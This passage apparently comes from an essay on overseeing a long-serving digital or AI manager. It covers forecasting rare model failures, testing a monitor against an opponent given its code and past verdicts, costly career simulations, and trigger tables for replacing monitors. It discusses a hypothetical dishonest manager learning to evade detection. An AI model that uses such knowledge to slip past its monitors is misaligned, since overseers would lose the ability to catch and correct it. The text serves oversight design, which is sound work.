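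Researchers have had some success in forecasting rare failures when nobody is learning. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, then studies how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10<sup>−6</sup>. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a probability of about 10<sup>−4.5</sup>, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10<sup>−3.4</sup>, or one in 2,400.

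When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their method assumes that the test questions and the later ones come from the same source, and they tested misuse with attackers who don't adapt. A manager who learns will act differently in year ten than in year one, so the method can't forecast how far detection will fall. It could still help estimate how often innocent orders will run into a rare fault.

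Finding rare behaviour in a test also still takes a lot of sampling. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a language model to produce examples of its own rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat simply sampling until real examples appear and then training the model on them. If the behaviour occurs once in a million samples, this approach needs about a million samples for each example.

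The owner can avoid some of this extrapolation by testing the monitor against an opponent that already knows what a long-serving manager might learn. The testers give the opponent the monitor's code, settings and past verdicts, and withhold only the fresh random draws. If the monitor still detects 45 percent of harmful acts, an equally able opponent that had to learn the same facts from the monitor's responses should evade it no more often. The owner can use 45 percent as a cautious estimate for later years, but it may still be too high, because a digital person could be more capable than the test opponent and would have far longer to think.

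Simulating a whole career would avoid the extrapolation, but it would be expensive, as Finnveden and colleagues warn. If each mock order costs one cent, simulating ten years costs $36,500 for one opponent and $730,000 for twenty. A century would cost $7.3 million for all twenty. The simulation also has to be convincing, with mock customers who remember what they ordered eight years earlier and suppliers whose prices change plausibly.

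Finnveden and colleagues argue that testers at least as capable as the system they test would notice any flaw that could give the test away. The Houston results suggest some caution about this, because the quality staff tried hard to imitate real cases, but analysts who handled such evidence every day noticed details the staff had overlooked. After ten years, the manager will know the plant's orders better than almost anyone who could design a test.

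Testing copies of the manager would be more realistic, but much harder to justify. Finnveden and colleagues imagine learning about a digital human's motives by running copies in various environments, some for years. If twenty copies each spent ten years in a simulated plant, they would live a combined 200 years in a world the owner had faked. Afterwards, the owner would have to decide what to do with twenty persons whose customers and friends had never existed. An owner who can't test a lifetime of behavior without doing this should accept the uncertainty and limit what the manager can do alone.

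### When to replace the monitor or tighten limits

The owner should decide in advance which results will lead to action. In the earlier example, a 5 percent chance of detection was enough to deter a violation. If the monitor inspects 6 percent of acts, its inspections must find at least 83 percent of the violations they cover. If reviewers find only 70 of 100 planted violations, the true rate is probably between 60 and 79 percent, which is too low. The owner should then inspect more acts until a better monitor is ready.

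Other signs call for different responses, and most of them can have innocent causes.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A second measure finds violations that the monitor passed | Errors in the second measure | Cap the value of such orders and repair the gap |
| Inspected orders have fewer problems than the rest | Reviewers corrected them before the count | Replace the source of random draws |
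| A later review finds a kind of violation that the monitor always missed | The rules have changed since | Check every order of that kind |
| The monitor has used up its query budget | Ordinary work used it up | Replace the monitor's secret part |
| The manager has seen more responses than any test opponent | The plant has grown | Repeat the test with a longer run and limit risky acts until then |

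A fall in the number of flags is only a weak sign that the monitoring has stopped working, because honest managers also learn what causes false alarms and fill in forms more carefully. The owner should investigate if flags fall while a second measure finds as many problems as before.

Over a long career, chance alone will set off some of these triggers. If the owner runs three statistical tests a month and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the owner can expect about 18 false alarms in ten years. To reduce that to one, the owner would have to set each test to give a false alarm only once in 360 times. Detecting the same problem would then take nearly twice as much data, so the earlier comparison of inspected and uninspected orders would take about 86 days instead of 46.

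None of these signs proves that the manager has done anything wrong, because an honest manager can know a worn-out monitor just as well as a dishonest manager can. The first response should therefore be to repair the monitor or limit particular acts, and the owner should tell the manager about any new limit. Each limit should lapse on a set date unless a further check confirms the problem. Otherwise, a single chance result could restrict an honest manager for centuries.
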